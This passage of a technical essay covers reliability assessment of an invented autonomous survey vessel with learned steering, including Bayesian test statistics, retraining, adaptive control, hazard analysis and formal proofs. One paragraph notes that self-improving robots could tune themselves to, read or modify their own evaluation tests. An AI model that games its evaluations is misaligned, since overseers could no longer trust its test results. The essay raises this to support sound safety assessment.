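CBI needs fewer hours than the zero-failure calculation only when the prior confidence is above about 56%. The requirement also depends on the engineering goal, and it rises to 37,400 hours if the assessor is 90% confident of a goal only slightly stricter than the target, such as one failure per 12,500 hours. This kind of prior gives no support for any failure rate lower than the goal, however long the testing lasts.

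Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. With 90% prior confidence in a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, CBI reduced the RAND report's requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% prior confidence, it raised the requirement to 476 million. A fourfold reduction is useful, but a 200-hour trial would still be too short to demonstrate the survey vessel's target. To reach 95% confidence after that trial, the assessor would need to start with 94.9%.

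Much therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 90% in advance. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems, on simulation, and on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical about track records. In their example, an observer who starts in ignorance and sees a development method succeed on all n of its previous products has an expected probability of success next time of (n + 1) / (n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight. For the survey vessel's developers, each success would be an earlier vessel shown over many thousands of hours to have met a similar goal. The earlier vessels would also have to resemble this one closely, and there is no accepted measure of resemblance between two trained networks.

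A simple stopping device is probably the better foundation. If it works independently of the network and engineers can test it thoroughly, it limits the damage from the network's errors. An assessor should still check that stopping is safe, since it may not be in a shipping lane.

If a dangerous failure occurs during the trial, CBI also needs a floor, the lowest failure rate that anyone could credibly claim given broken shafts and other mechanical accidents. If the floor for the survey vessel is one failure per 10 million hours, and the prior confidence is 90% as before, a single dangerous failure raises the requirement from 8,300 hours to about 77,000, well above the classical requirement of 47,000 after one failure. The increase is so large because the least favourable assumption is now that a good vessel would almost never fail, so one that has failed is probably not good.

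The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, worked out the solution for the chance that a system will run without failure in future. For the survey vessel, with 90% prior confidence and 200 clean hours, it gives at least a 91% chance of a clean first year. The worst case is a 10% possibility that the vessel fails about once in 800 hours, rarely enough to survive the trial but often enough to fail within the year. An assessor who reused the prior from the earlier calculation, with the 10% just above the target, would get 96%, which is too optimistic because that prior was the worst case for a different question. The observer who started in ignorance got 9% from the same 200 hours, so nearly all the difference between 9% and 91% comes from what the assessor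 believed before the trial.

### When clean hours are connected

All these figures, including those from CBI, assume that the hours are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens if the assessor has some doubt about that. In their model, a test has one probability of failing and another of failing right after a failed test. When the second is higher, failures cluster and successes come in long runs.

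In one example, a system passed all 100,000 of its tests. An assessor who was sure that the tests were independent could be 99% confident that the probability of failure per test was below 0.000047. If the assessor allowed just a 0.35% chance of clustering, they could claim only that it was below 0.1, a limit more than 2,000 times higher.

Beyond a certain point, more clean tests reduce the assessor's confidence in the system. A very long clean run might mean that the system is excellent, but it might also mean that every test was easy or that the equipment was not recording failures. As the run gets longer, it becomes less likely that a merely good system would have produced it, while easy tests and faulty recording remain as plausible as before. A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the conditions were not always easy and that the recorder works. However, each failure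 still adds a great deal to the testing required.

Salako and Zhao found one exception. Clean tests never reduce confidence in a system that might contain no faults at all. This can apply to a very simple protection device, but hardly to a neural network that steers among waves and traffic. To counter the unwelcome explanations for a clean trial, the survey vessel's owner can record the wave height and traffic for every hour, which would show that the trial included difficult conditions. The owner can also use the deliberate close passes to show that the observers would have noticed a failure.

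### What a failure record should contain

When a failure occurs during a trial, it matters what the crew writes down. They might log only "one dangerous failure", or they might add that the vessel failed to give way to a ship crossing from starboard, in 1.2 m waves, under release 1.0 of the network.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, tested how much this detail affects a CBI estimate. Their example is a car's safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to intervene. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one. They compared assessors who know which type of failure occurred with assessors who know only that a failure occurred.

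All the assessors need the same number of clean decisions if there are no failures, but very different numbers after a single failure. In one example, the monitor first fails after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who takes account of the type of failure then needs about 10 trillion more to return to 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it. If the assessor has set a minimum for the total failure probability but not for each type, no amount of further testing can restore that confidence. The monitor is a mathematical example, not a real device, and these numbers are far beyond any sea trial, but the same effect occurs at any scale.

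Suppose the survey vessel's assessor can rule out a perfect vessel, but not a good one that never fails to give way and whose rare failures are all groundings. If the vessel then fails to give way, it can't be that kind of good vessel, so it must be a worse one. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can't draw this conclusion, so their estimate of the vessel's dependability stays higher, even though CBI is designed to be cautious. CBI gives the least favourable conclusion for the evidence it is given, but it doesn't correct for evidence that someone left out.

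When a record does not give the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest. If the monitor has two unclassified failures, for example, they could be two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. The owner can avoid this problem by deciding on the failure types before the trial and setting a separate, justified minimum for the rate of each. The method still assumes that the system and its environment do not change, and it does not allow for mislabelled failures.

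Good labels require more detailed records than logbook notes. In a large US field trial of connected cars, recorders stored vehicle and sensor data ten times a second with synchronised video, and analysts classified the alerts afterwards. The survey vessel could similarly record the version of its network, sensor readings, thruster commands and the positions of nearby boats.

Takeovers by the safety crew are the hardest events to classify. If an officer takes the helm and the other boat passes safely, nobody has seen what the network would have done. The analysts have to replay the moments before the takeover in a simulator and estimate whether the vessel would have come within 20 m of the other boat. The other skipper might also have reacted, so the replay has to include a model of that person's behaviour. The owner's count of failures at sea therefore depends partly on the simulator that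 the sea trial was supposed to check.

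## When the system changes after it has been tested

Suppose the survey vessel passes its trial and works for a season under release 1.0 of its steering network. Over the winter, the operator retrains the network on the season's recordings and sends release 1.1 to the vessel. The owner still has the results of the matched simulator runs, the 15,000 simulated encounters and the 200 hours at sea, but they all come from release 1.0, which no longer steers the vessel. How well they support a claim about release 1.1 depends on what changed and what the developers can show about the change.

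### How learning undermines earlier tests

The simplest problem is that the tested version is no longer in use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the rule that testing supports a reliability claim only if the tested software is the same version as the software in use. Engineers can often relax this rule for conventional software because they can read the change. If a programmer corrects a spelling mistake on a display, nobody has to repeat the steering tests. Retraining, however, may slightly alter every parameter in a network, and nobody can identify the ones that handle crossing traffic and confirm they are unchanged. The developers therefore can't easily tell which old tests still apply.

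A changed policy also takes the vessel into different situations. Suppose release 1.0 spends 2% of its hours close to a breakwater, where it fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours, and the rest in open water, where it fails dangerously once per 50,000 hours. Its overall rate is 0.4 dangerous failures per 10,000 hours, well within the owner's target. Release 1.1 has learned to give other ships more room, so it spends 10% of its hours close to the breakwater. Even if its failure rate in each place is unchanged, its overall rate rises to 1.2 per 10,000 hours and it misses the target. The operational profile depends partly on the controller, so an assessor can't assume that a new release will have the same profile as the old one.

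The vessel's behaviour also shapes the data it learns from. At one encounter every two hours, a season of 2,000 hours contains 1,000 encounters, but a cautious network may come within 50 m of another boat in only five of them. Retraining on this record teaches the network mostly about easy encounters and little about escaping from dangerous ones, and the network may lose some of the skill it gained in the simulator. Retraining can also fit the network to temporary conditions. If weed on the hull slows the vessel's turns in late summer, the network may learn to steer harder. The same commands would then turn the vessel too sharply after the yard cleans the hull in spring.

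### A changed environment

If the vessel moves to a busier coast with the same network, the earlier results still hold for the conditions they came from. An assessor can reweight them to match how often each type of encounter occurs on the new coast, but only for conditions the tests included. If the new coast has short, steep waves over a shoal and the old one had none, the assessor has no results for those waves to reweight.

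An adaptive controller makes this harder because its settings change as the water does. Chaffre, Wheare and colleagues (2023) tested one on a BlueROV in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance*. A learned policy continually adjusted the parameters of a conventional controller while the vehicle operated in an indoor pool, where two extra thrusters created currents it could not measure. They report control performance three times higher than with a non-adaptive controller of the same structure, although they had trained the policy in simulation on a different vehicle.

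In earlier work, the team compared a learned adaptive controller with one derived from stability theory. Both kept the vehicle about equally stable, but the controllers' internal parameters were much more stable in one than in the other. A steady track at sea is therefore not enough to show that an adaptive controller has settled, and a trial log should include the controller's internal parameters as well as the vessel's position.

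### Damage inside the vessel

A blocked or broken thruster changes how the vessel responds to commands, even in familiar water. Mahesh, Paine and colleagues studied this with a small twin-hulled boat, the Heron, on the Charles River in Massachusetts (*Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis*, 2024). Their adaptive controller repeats four steps many times a second.

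1. A reference model calculates how an undamaged boat would respond to the latest command.
2. The controller compares this with the boat's measured motion.
3. If the difference is large enough to matter, the controller adjusts a set of weights to reduce it. A mathematical limit keeps the weights within a fixed range.
4. The weights produce a correction, which the controller adds to the commands of an ordinary fixed controller.

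This is bounded adaptation, although the adjustable part is a small set of mathematical functions rather than a deep neural network. The team compared it with two fixed controllers. One was a standard PID controller, which reacts to the size, duration and rate of change of an error and had been used on the Heron for about seven years. The other, LQR-PI, was the newer controller to which the team had added the adaptive part. They ran the boat up and down a line with a series of turns, then repeated the course with a 50% loss of left thrust, with a bucket dragging, and with a small sail catching the wind. The table shows the root-mean-square position error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors.

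| Condition | PID, fixed | LQR-PI, fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural wind, waves and current | 0.94 m | 0.47 m | 0.45 m |
| Left thruster command halved | 2.54 m | 0.45 m | 0.49 m |
| Dragging a bucket | 1.89 m | 0.57 m | 0.43 m |
| Sail deployed | 1.07 m | 0.65 m | 0.59 m |

The older controller coped badly with the weakened thruster, but the newer fixed controller did slightly better than the adaptive one, so adaptation does not explain the improvement. Adaptation helped most with the bucket. These figures all come from one day in November 2023, at the end of a season with more than 80 missions on the same stretch of river. The team imposed the thruster fault in software because a real blockage could have permanently damaged the boat. The tests therefore did not include the vibration or uneven thrust that a real blockage might cause.

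The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded this research, and its Learning Introspective Control programme (LINC) seeks the same ability for ships, ground vehicles and drones. DARPA's *LINC* describes a system that continually compares a vehicle's behaviour with a learned model, determines whether a difference could threaten stability or control, installs a new control law if necessary, and informs the operator. According to IEN's *Boeing Company's FALCON Program Helps Uncrewed Vehicles Adapt in Unpredictable Situations*, the team from Aurora Flight Sciences and MIT has moved from 1.5 m boats to a 5 m vessel for the programme's first phase. The larger boat has different dynamics, so the smaller boats' hours on the river cannot simply be counted as testing of the larger one.

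Some of the programme's early tests used ground robots. DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) reports that after high winds damaged one robot's treads, it positioned its body like a sail and used the wind to help it up a slope. DARPA called such new behaviours "pleasant surprises". They are impressive, but they would concern an assessor because nobody had tested them. If the survey vessel started using the wind in a similar way beside a shipping lane, other crews might find its sideways drift harder to predict than a simple loss of power.

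### A new mission

A controller that has worked for years can fail at a new task. Mahesh and colleagues tested their boats on two new tasks. In the first, one Heron had to hold its position beside another moving Heron, as ships do when they transfer supplies at sea, while software imitated the force that pulls two large hulls together. Under the PID controller, this force alone made the attempt fail and triggered emergency collision avoidance. With adaptive controllers, the boats completed the task even after the team added a dragging bucket and thruster faults.

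The second task was to pass through a virtual canal 8 m wide with a simulated pull towards the banks. Halfway along, the team deployed the sail and halved the left thrust. The boat ran into the virtual bank under the PID controller but reached the end under the adaptive one. The results show that seven years of service were poor evidence for tasks the boat had never performed, but they do not show that adaptation was necessary, because the team did not try the newer fixed controller in either task.

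The people who assign new work may not realise that they are changing the safety claim. John-Francis Mergen, the manager of LINC, told DARPA (2021) that engineers start with well-made control systems, and then someone's addition or modification alters "the safe operating limits". For the survey vessel, the change could be a heavier sonar, a towed instrument, or an order to survey closer to a harbour wall. The operator should treat each of these as a change to the system even if nobody has touched the software.

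### The case for letting a vessel adapt

Forbidding adaptation to keep the test results valid is risky because a vessel that cannot adapt may fail when it is damaged, as the Girona 500 did when it lost a thruster. A surface boat near harbour can sometimes stop and wait for help, but an AUV under ice or a boat drifting towards rocks may have no safe place to stop.

Suppose the survey vessel has a thruster fault once per 2,000 hours, and a fixed controller turns 30% of these faults into dangerous failures. That is 1.5 dangerous failures per 10,000 hours, which already exceeds the target. If adaptation reduces the share to 5%, the rate from this cause falls to 0.25. Adaptation is worth having if it causes no more than 1.25 extra dangerous failures per 10,000 hours, for example by reacting to a faulty speed sensor when nothing else is wrong with the boat.

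The benefit of adaptation is much easier to test than the harm. The developers can deliberately induce thruster faults, and 59 successful recoveries out of 59 would show, at 95% confidence, that adaptation fails in no more than about 5% of such faults. To show that adaptation causes no more than 1.25 extra failures per 10,000 hours of normal running, they would need about 24,000 hours without such a failure. A report can therefore contain many successful recoveries without establishing how often adaptation causes failures in normal running.

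A fixed network can also tolerate faults if it has trained with them. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, trained a controller for a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters. During training, a second network that scored the robot's progress received the true state of every thruster, but the controller did not. The finished controller needed no fault sensors. It reached its goal in every run with one faulty thruster and in 70.2% of runs with four, compared with 4.8% for a controller trained without faults. With four faulty thrusters, it succeeded in 96.2% of runs when they were partly weakened but only 52.2% when they were dead. The simulated robot moved on a flat plane, so these results are only suggestive for boats.

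Training with faults keeps the controller in service the same as the one that was tested, so owners should try it first. It helps less with damage that nobody thought to include in training, which is where the argument for adaptation is strongest.

Designers can also limit what an adaptive system must achieve after damage. In *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots*, Hamamatsu, Remmas and colleagues (2025) trained a controller only to bring a damaged robot to the surface using its remaining actuators. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes lake experiments with a more ambitious design in which a language model plans a new route after a rudder fault. A separate solver then checks the route against limits on area, speed and turning radius. Testers can examine the solver thoroughly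 even though they cannot predict every route. However, the solver's turning-radius limit has to match the damaged vehicle, which may not turn as tightly as the healthy one.

### What each kind of learning leaves valid

Test results for the hull, thrusters and sensors usually remain valid after a software change. Whether the evidence about steering remains valid depends much more on how the system learns. The table assumes that the environment and mission stay the same.

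| Earlier evidence | Fixed after training | Bounded adaptation | In-service learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of simulator and vessel | Still valid | Valid for the settings it included | Needs repeating with the new network |
| Simulated encounters | Still valid | Valid for the settings and recent histories it included | Need repeating |
| Hours at sea | All count | Count mainly for the settings in use at the time | Count only through an argument that links the two versions |

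A fixed network has an advantage here, but wear, a new payload or different traffic can still invalidate its test evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots with learned control, extends the principle to the whole machine, stating that evidence for one configuration, task or environment "cannot be presumed valid after a material change". This rule is hard to apply because people often learn which changes are material only after a failure.

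Bounded adaptation falls between the other two. The controller that Jiang and colleagues ran on two surface vessels summarises a boat's dynamics in nine numbers. Testing five values of each would require almost two million combinations, before adding waves or traffic. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the variation in these numbers lay along a few directions, so testers may be able to focus on far fewer combinations. They would still need to check that damage does not push the numbers into a region that the healthy boats never reached.

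### Fleet hours divided among versions

A larger fleet might provide the operating hours that are infeasible to collect in a sea trial. Ten identical survey vessels, each operating for 3,000 hours a year, accumulate 30,000 hours in one year. If no dangerous failures occur, that is enough to support the target of at most one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours at 95% confidence, provided the hours are independent and nothing changes.

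If the operator updates the network every month, each version gets a twelfth of those hours:

10 vessels × 3,000 hours ÷ 12 = 2,500 hours

By the zero-failure rule, 2,500 hours without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 ÷ 2,500, or 12 failures per 10,000 hours. This is twelve times the target. The owner would need 120 vessels to gather 30,000 hours on each monthly version.

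The twelve clean months together support a claim about the average failure rate of the twelve versions, but the owner needs to know the failure rate of the latest one. Suppose the first eleven versions never fail and the twelfth fails on average once per 2,500 hours, four times the target rate. The twelfth still has a 37% chance of a clean month, in which case the record for the whole year would show no failures.

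With annual updates, the 30,000 hours all come from one version, but the fleet completes them on the day the operator retires that version. To use that evidence, the owner has to keep the version longer, run a larger fleet, or find a sound way to apply some of it to the next version.

### Belief after repeated updates

The obvious way to transfer evidence from an old version to a new one is to argue that the new one is no worse. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the current release meets the target and 90% sure that the next update does not raise the failure rate. If both beliefs are true, the new release meets the target too.

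The assessor has a 5% doubt about the release and a 10% doubt about the update. In the least favourable case the two doubts never overlap, so they add up to 15%. The guaranteed belief that the new release meets the target is therefore

95% + 90% − 100% = 85%

Each further update with the same 10% doubt lowers the guarantee by another ten percentage points. It falls to 75% after two updates, 5% after nine and zero after ten.

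The vessel may still be safe after the tenth update. If the doubts were independent, the belief after ten updates would be 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 33%, which is still far too low for approval. However, the assessor may have no grounds for assuming independence, because the same team retrains each release using the same tools and similar data.

To keep the guarantee at 90% or more through a year of monthly updates, the assessor would need to be about 99.6% sure that each update does no harm. Making fewer, larger updates may not help, since a large update usually deserves less trust than a small one. New tests on the current release can restore the lost confidence, but the assessor has to work out how many are needed.

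### Carrying evidence across a change

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can answer this question. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to two versions of a self-driving car, and the same mathematics applies to hours at sea. The method needs four assumptions.

1. Before any testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the old version meets a strict engineering goal, ε.
2. The assessor has confidence φ that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's.
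3. Neither version can have a failure rate below a floor, p₀.
4. Each version stays the same during its own hours, which are independent and contain no failures.

After T₁ clean hours on the old version and T₂ on the new one, the lowest justified confidence that the new version meets the required rate p is

A / (A + B + C)

where

A = (θ + φ − 1) × e^(−ε(T₁ + T₂))

B = (1 − θ) × e^(−p(T₁ + T₂))

C = (1 − φ) × e^(−p₀T₁ − pT₂)

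The three terms represent the least favourable possibilities. In A, both versions just meet the engineering goal. In B, both are slightly worse than the required rate. In C, the old version was almost perfect, but the new one is slightly worse than required. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

Suppose the survey vessel's assessor starts with 90% confidence in a goal of one failure per 100,000 hours, with a floor of one per 10 million. The fleet then completes 8,300 clean hours on the old release, just enough to give 95% confidence that the release meets the target. The table shows how many clean hours the new release needs to return to 95%.

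| Confidence that the update does no harm | Clean hours needed on the new release |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 2,400 |
| 90% | 14,500 |
| 80% | 21,900 |

With complete certainty about the update, the old hours count in full. At 99% certainty, the ten-vessel fleet would need almost a month to recover, and by then the operator would be sending the next update. At 90%, the new release needs more hours than the old one did.

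Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. After the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, the new one needed no further miles if the assessor was certain that it was no worse, about 19 million if the assessor was 99% confident, and about 170 million at 80% confidence. The last figure is higher than the 69 million the old version needed because the assessor had strong direct grounds for trusting the old version but trusts the new one only by comparison. If the developers can show directly that the new version probably meets the engineering goal, the assessor should use that evidence as well.

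A very long clean record for the old release can increase the number of hours the new one needs. With 90% confidence in the update, the new release needs about 13,500 hours if the old one ran cleanly for 30,000, but about 20,600 if it ran cleanly for 100,000. The longer record makes it more likely that the old release was nearly perfect, which is hard to match, so the small initial doubt about the update matters more.

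Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied a related method to a vehicle that stays the same while its environment changes. Their example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. They assumed 80% confidence in the engineering goal for each season separately, and 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence was 84.4% without any winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The winter scenarios added about as much confidence as 120 new summer ones would have. This usefully reduces the new testing needed, but by much less than simply adding the two totals would suggest. They left changes to the system itself for future work.

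### What would justify "no worse than before"

All these calculations depend heavily on φ, which the mathematics does not supply. For a change of environment, an assessor can compare how often difficult conditions occur. In the example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, adverse scenarios made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. This difference makes the claim plausible, but no formula converts it into 90% confidence. For the survey vessel, summer might bring more yachts as well as fewer storms.

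For a software update, developers usually rely on *regression testing*, in which they repeat earlier tests to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Suppose the survey vessel's developers keep a bank of 1,000 difficult simulated encounters and run both releases on each. Release 1.1 passes 21 that release 1.0 failed, and fails 9 that release 1.0 passed. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) expresses the gain from such paired results as

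gain = (2q − 1) × d

where d is the share of tests on which the versions differ and q is the share of those that favour the new one. Here d is 0.03 and q is 0.7, so the gain is 0.012, or 12 encounters in 1,000. If the versions were equally good, the new one would win at least 21 of the 30 differences only about 2% of the time.

The new release is therefore probably better on this bank of encounters, but it could still be more dangerous at sea, where the failure rate may rise if the 21 repaired failures involve rare combinations of faults and the 9 new ones involve ordinary crossing traffic. The developers should examine every new failure and weight the results by the operational profile. They should also run the new release on 15,000 fresh random encounters, which costs much less than a sea trial.

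A higher average is weak evidence when there are few tests. *SGM* (2025), a study of programs that modify themselves, gives an image-recognition example in which two updates gained an average of 2.35 and 2.22 percentage points over 25 and 30 paired runs, respectively. The lower confidence bounds were about −80 and −66 points, so the runs were not enough to certify either update as an improvement. Other statistical methods might give tighter bounds, but an assessor should ask for the uncertainty as well as the average.

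A test bank provides weaker evidence the more it is reused. If developers try twelve updates that bring no improvement, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass. Developers may also unintentionally tune the network to the bank. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots which improve themselves need an independent evaluator, with tests that the learning process cannot read, train on or modify. When evaluators add new tests, they should either rerun older versions of the system or keep a fixed subset of tests for comparison, because scores on different sets of tests do not measure the same thing.

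An updated system can do very well in regression tests and still be unsafe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of developers who infer that an updated language model is safe because it matches or exceeds the safety benchmark results of two predecessors, both used safely for over a year. The inference depends on how well the benchmarks represent real use, and the predecessors may have been safe for reasons the benchmarks did not measure.

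Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a simple protective device stays the same through every update and prevents most of the learned system's errors from causing harm, the failure rate of the whole vehicle might stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new network makes new errors that the device may not catch. The survey vessel's developers could test the device against the errors of each new release instead of assuming that it will work as well as before.

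### Four ways to manage change

An owner who freezes the network and retests it after every change keeps the clearest evidence, but the retesting is slow. Each 200-hour trial takes about 34 days once lost days are included, so an operator with monthly updates would never finish one before the next update was due. Freezing the network also leaves known faults in service. If the developers discover that it misjudges tugs with long tows, the owner has to keep the vessel in harbour, restrict its work, or release a repair with less evidence than the original had.

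Adaptation within proven limits lets the vessel respond at once without creating a new release. Its main drawback is the testing needed to prove the limits. The 720,000 runs needed for three adjustable parameters would take about 18 hours on 10,000 simulated copies. The developers can do this many runs in simulation but not at sea. Narrower limits are easier to test but reduce the range of damage the vessel can survive.

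If the operator trains the network ashore and releases numbered versions, assessors know which version to test and when to arrange any additional survey under the MASS Code. This requires *change control*, a procedure for proposing, testing, approving and recording each change. For each release, the operator should keep the training data, the parameters, the simulator version, the test results and the reason for the change, along with the previous release in case the new one has to be withdrawn. Keeping these records costs money, and the vessel must wait for improvements that it could have learned while operating.

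A system that learns on board can respond fastest to unforeseen damage, but it may never stay the same long enough to be tested. Assessors then have to evaluate the learning process itself. They could simulate whole seasons of learning and test the network that each season produces. To show at 95% confidence that no more than 1% of seasons end with an unacceptable network, they would need to simulate 299 seasons and find every resulting network acceptable. With 2,000 hours of learning per season and 15,000 encounters to test each network, this would take about a week with 10,000 simulated copies running in parallel.

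The computing time is manageable, but the simulator would have to include whatever the vessel might learn from at sea. Owners want on-board learning mainly for events that nobody foresaw, which are the ones most likely to be missing from the simulator. Testing only the final networks would also miss a dangerous version that steered the vessel for an hour before further learning corrected it.

For the survey vessel, the most defensible arrangement is probably one release a year from shore, with bounded adaptation between releases and extra releases only for serious faults. The owner would accept somewhat poorer steering late in the season so that evidence about each release has time to accumulate. Unrestricted learning on board would be easier to justify for a vehicle under ice, which may never come back if it is damaged and keeps its tested controller.

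## Adding evidence from analysis of the design

The owner of the survey vessel cannot repeat a 200-hour sea trial after every change to the steering network, and even a trial without failures only supports a claim of at most one failure per 67 hours. Engineers can get further evidence without going to sea by analysing the design, the network and the way the developers trained it. This analysis can reveal hazards that nobody thought to test, and sometimes prove that a particular failure is impossible. But it always relies on assumptions about the water, the sensors or the traffic, which engineers still need to check with measurements.

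### Hazards in which no component fails

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by asking which parts could break. In fault tree analysis, for example, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents that this approach tends to miss because every part worked as designed. In one, drivers on Washington State car ferries could not start some rental cars on arrival. The rental company had installed anti-theft devices that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as the cars did while the ferry carried them.

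*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps.

1. Define the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which people and machines give commands and what feedback they receive.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command may be missing when the system needs it, be dangerous in the circumstances, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or too short a time.
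4. Work out how each unsafe control action could arise.

For the invented survey vessel, the loss might be a collision, and the hazard might be an unplanned pass within 20 m of another boat. Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, recommends naming the controller, the type of error, the command and the context in each unsafe control action. One example could be "the steering network commands an avoidance turn too late when a fishing boat alters course towards the vessel during a survey line".

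Suppose the radar software waits for 20 seconds of consistent echoes before it reports a ship's new course, because its specification requires few false alarms. The network learned to steer in a simulator that reported new courses at once, and it allows 15 seconds for an avoidance turn. While the sonar is recording, a survey computer limits how fast the vessel may turn, so an avoidance turn takes 35 seconds. The vessel therefore completes its turn 55 seconds after the fishing boat changes course. A boat approaching at 6 metres per second covers 330 m in that time, but the network allows for only 90 m.

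The radar software, the network and the survey computer would each pass their own tests. Simulated encounters would not reveal the problem either if the simulator supplied the true positions of other ships and left out the survey computer. The analysis gives the developers two new requirements: the network must allow for the radar delay, and the survey computer must lift its limit during an avoidance turn. It also gives them a new test, in which another boat changes course while the sonar is recording.

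In *A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Voutzoulidis and Tigkas (2026) identified a similar late manoeuvre in a concept design for a North Sea freight ship. They traced it to causes such as incomplete traffic information, delayed updates and a wrong estimate of collision risk. They combined STPA with fault trees, which can include probabilities, but did not calculate any because several of the ship's functions had no validated reliability data. The survey vessel's owner can therefore use STPA to learn what might go wrong, but not whether it will happen less than once in 10,000 hours.

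Leveson and Thomas state that in comparisons with older methods, STPA, their own method, found all the same accident scenarios and many more, at much lower cost. However, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Leveson and Thomas also promise early discovery of "unknown unknowns", but *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025) warns that unforeseen events may fall outside the control structure the analysts have drawn. Its own analysis of ships with degraded systems produced 31 unsafe control actions and 92 loss scenarios. If the survey vessel's analysts leave the survey computer out of their diagram, they will not find the conflict over the turning limit.

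Much of an STPA remains valid after retraining, because the losses, the hazards and the control structure stay the same as long as the network does the same job. But the reasons the network might act late can change, and analysts cannot find them by reading its parameters. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) address this in *RL-STPA* by dividing a mission into phases and testing the learned policy in each with disturbances such as sensor noise, slow actuators and wind. They use the hazards they find to change the training, then repeat the analysis on the new policy. They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery drone and acknowledge that it gives no formal guarantee. The survey vessel's operator could repeat such an analysis each winter for transits, survey lines, turns between lines and the return to harbour.

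### What a formal proof covers

A test shows what a system does with one set of inputs. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement for every input in a stated set. A computer program usually carries out or checks the proof. Engineers can apply formal verification to a whole control loop if they have equations for the vessel's motion. For example, *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021) models an autonomous boat's motion, waypoint navigation, autopilot and safety controller in a proof-checking program.

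A proof can also cover every setting that an adaptive controller may choose. Suppose a much simplified controller for the survey vessel corrects the heading once a second:

new error = (1 − k) × old error + d

Here k is the fraction of the heading error that the controller removes each second, and d is the push from wind and waves. The controller may adapt k to any value between 0.2 and 0.8, and d is never more than 2° in either direction. If the error starts at no more than 10°, then one second later it is at most 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10°, where 0.8 is the fraction of the error that remains when k is 0.2. The same reasoning applies to every following second, so the error never exceeds 10°.

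This short argument covers infinitely many values of k, whereas the 720,000 simulated runs for a vessel with three adjustable parameters covered only five values of each parameter. The argument also holds if k changes every second. The same may not be true for more realistic models, because a system can be stable at each of two fixed settings but unstable when it switches back and forth between them. An assessor should therefore check whether a proof for "all parameter values" still holds when the values change during operation, and how fast they can change.

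The assumptions matter just as much. If the compass can be wrong by up to s degrees, the guaranteed limit becomes

s + (largest d) / (smallest k)

With a compass error of 1°, the limit rises from 10° to 11°. If weed on the thrusters then halves the effect of every steering command, k can fall to 0.1 and the limit rises to 21°. The original proof is still valid but no longer describes the vessel. Engineers can enforce the limits on adaptation in software, as Mahesh and colleagues did for the adjustable weights in their boat's controller. They can't limit the waves, so they have to measure the disturbance at sea and restrict the vessel to conditions in which the assumption is reasonable.

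### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is harder to verify because it contains many small calculations that interact. One common approach is to work out the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose a network has one input, x, between 0 and 1. One neuron calculates x + 1, another calculates x, and the output is the first value minus the second, which is always 1. A verifier that treats the neurons separately gets ranges of 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, so it can establish only that the output lies between 0 and 2. It therefore cannot prove that the output is at least 0.5, even though the network meets that requirement.

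The verifier can try again by splitting the input range in half. For x between 0 and 0.5, the neurons' ranges are 1 to 1.5 and 0 to 0.5, so the output is at least 0.5. The other half gives the same result, which completes the proof.

Splitting takes much more computation as networks grow. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs creates more than a million cases, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 inputs. Newer verifiers reduce the work by tracking how neurons depend on one another and splitting only where it helps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on applying one of these programs to control.

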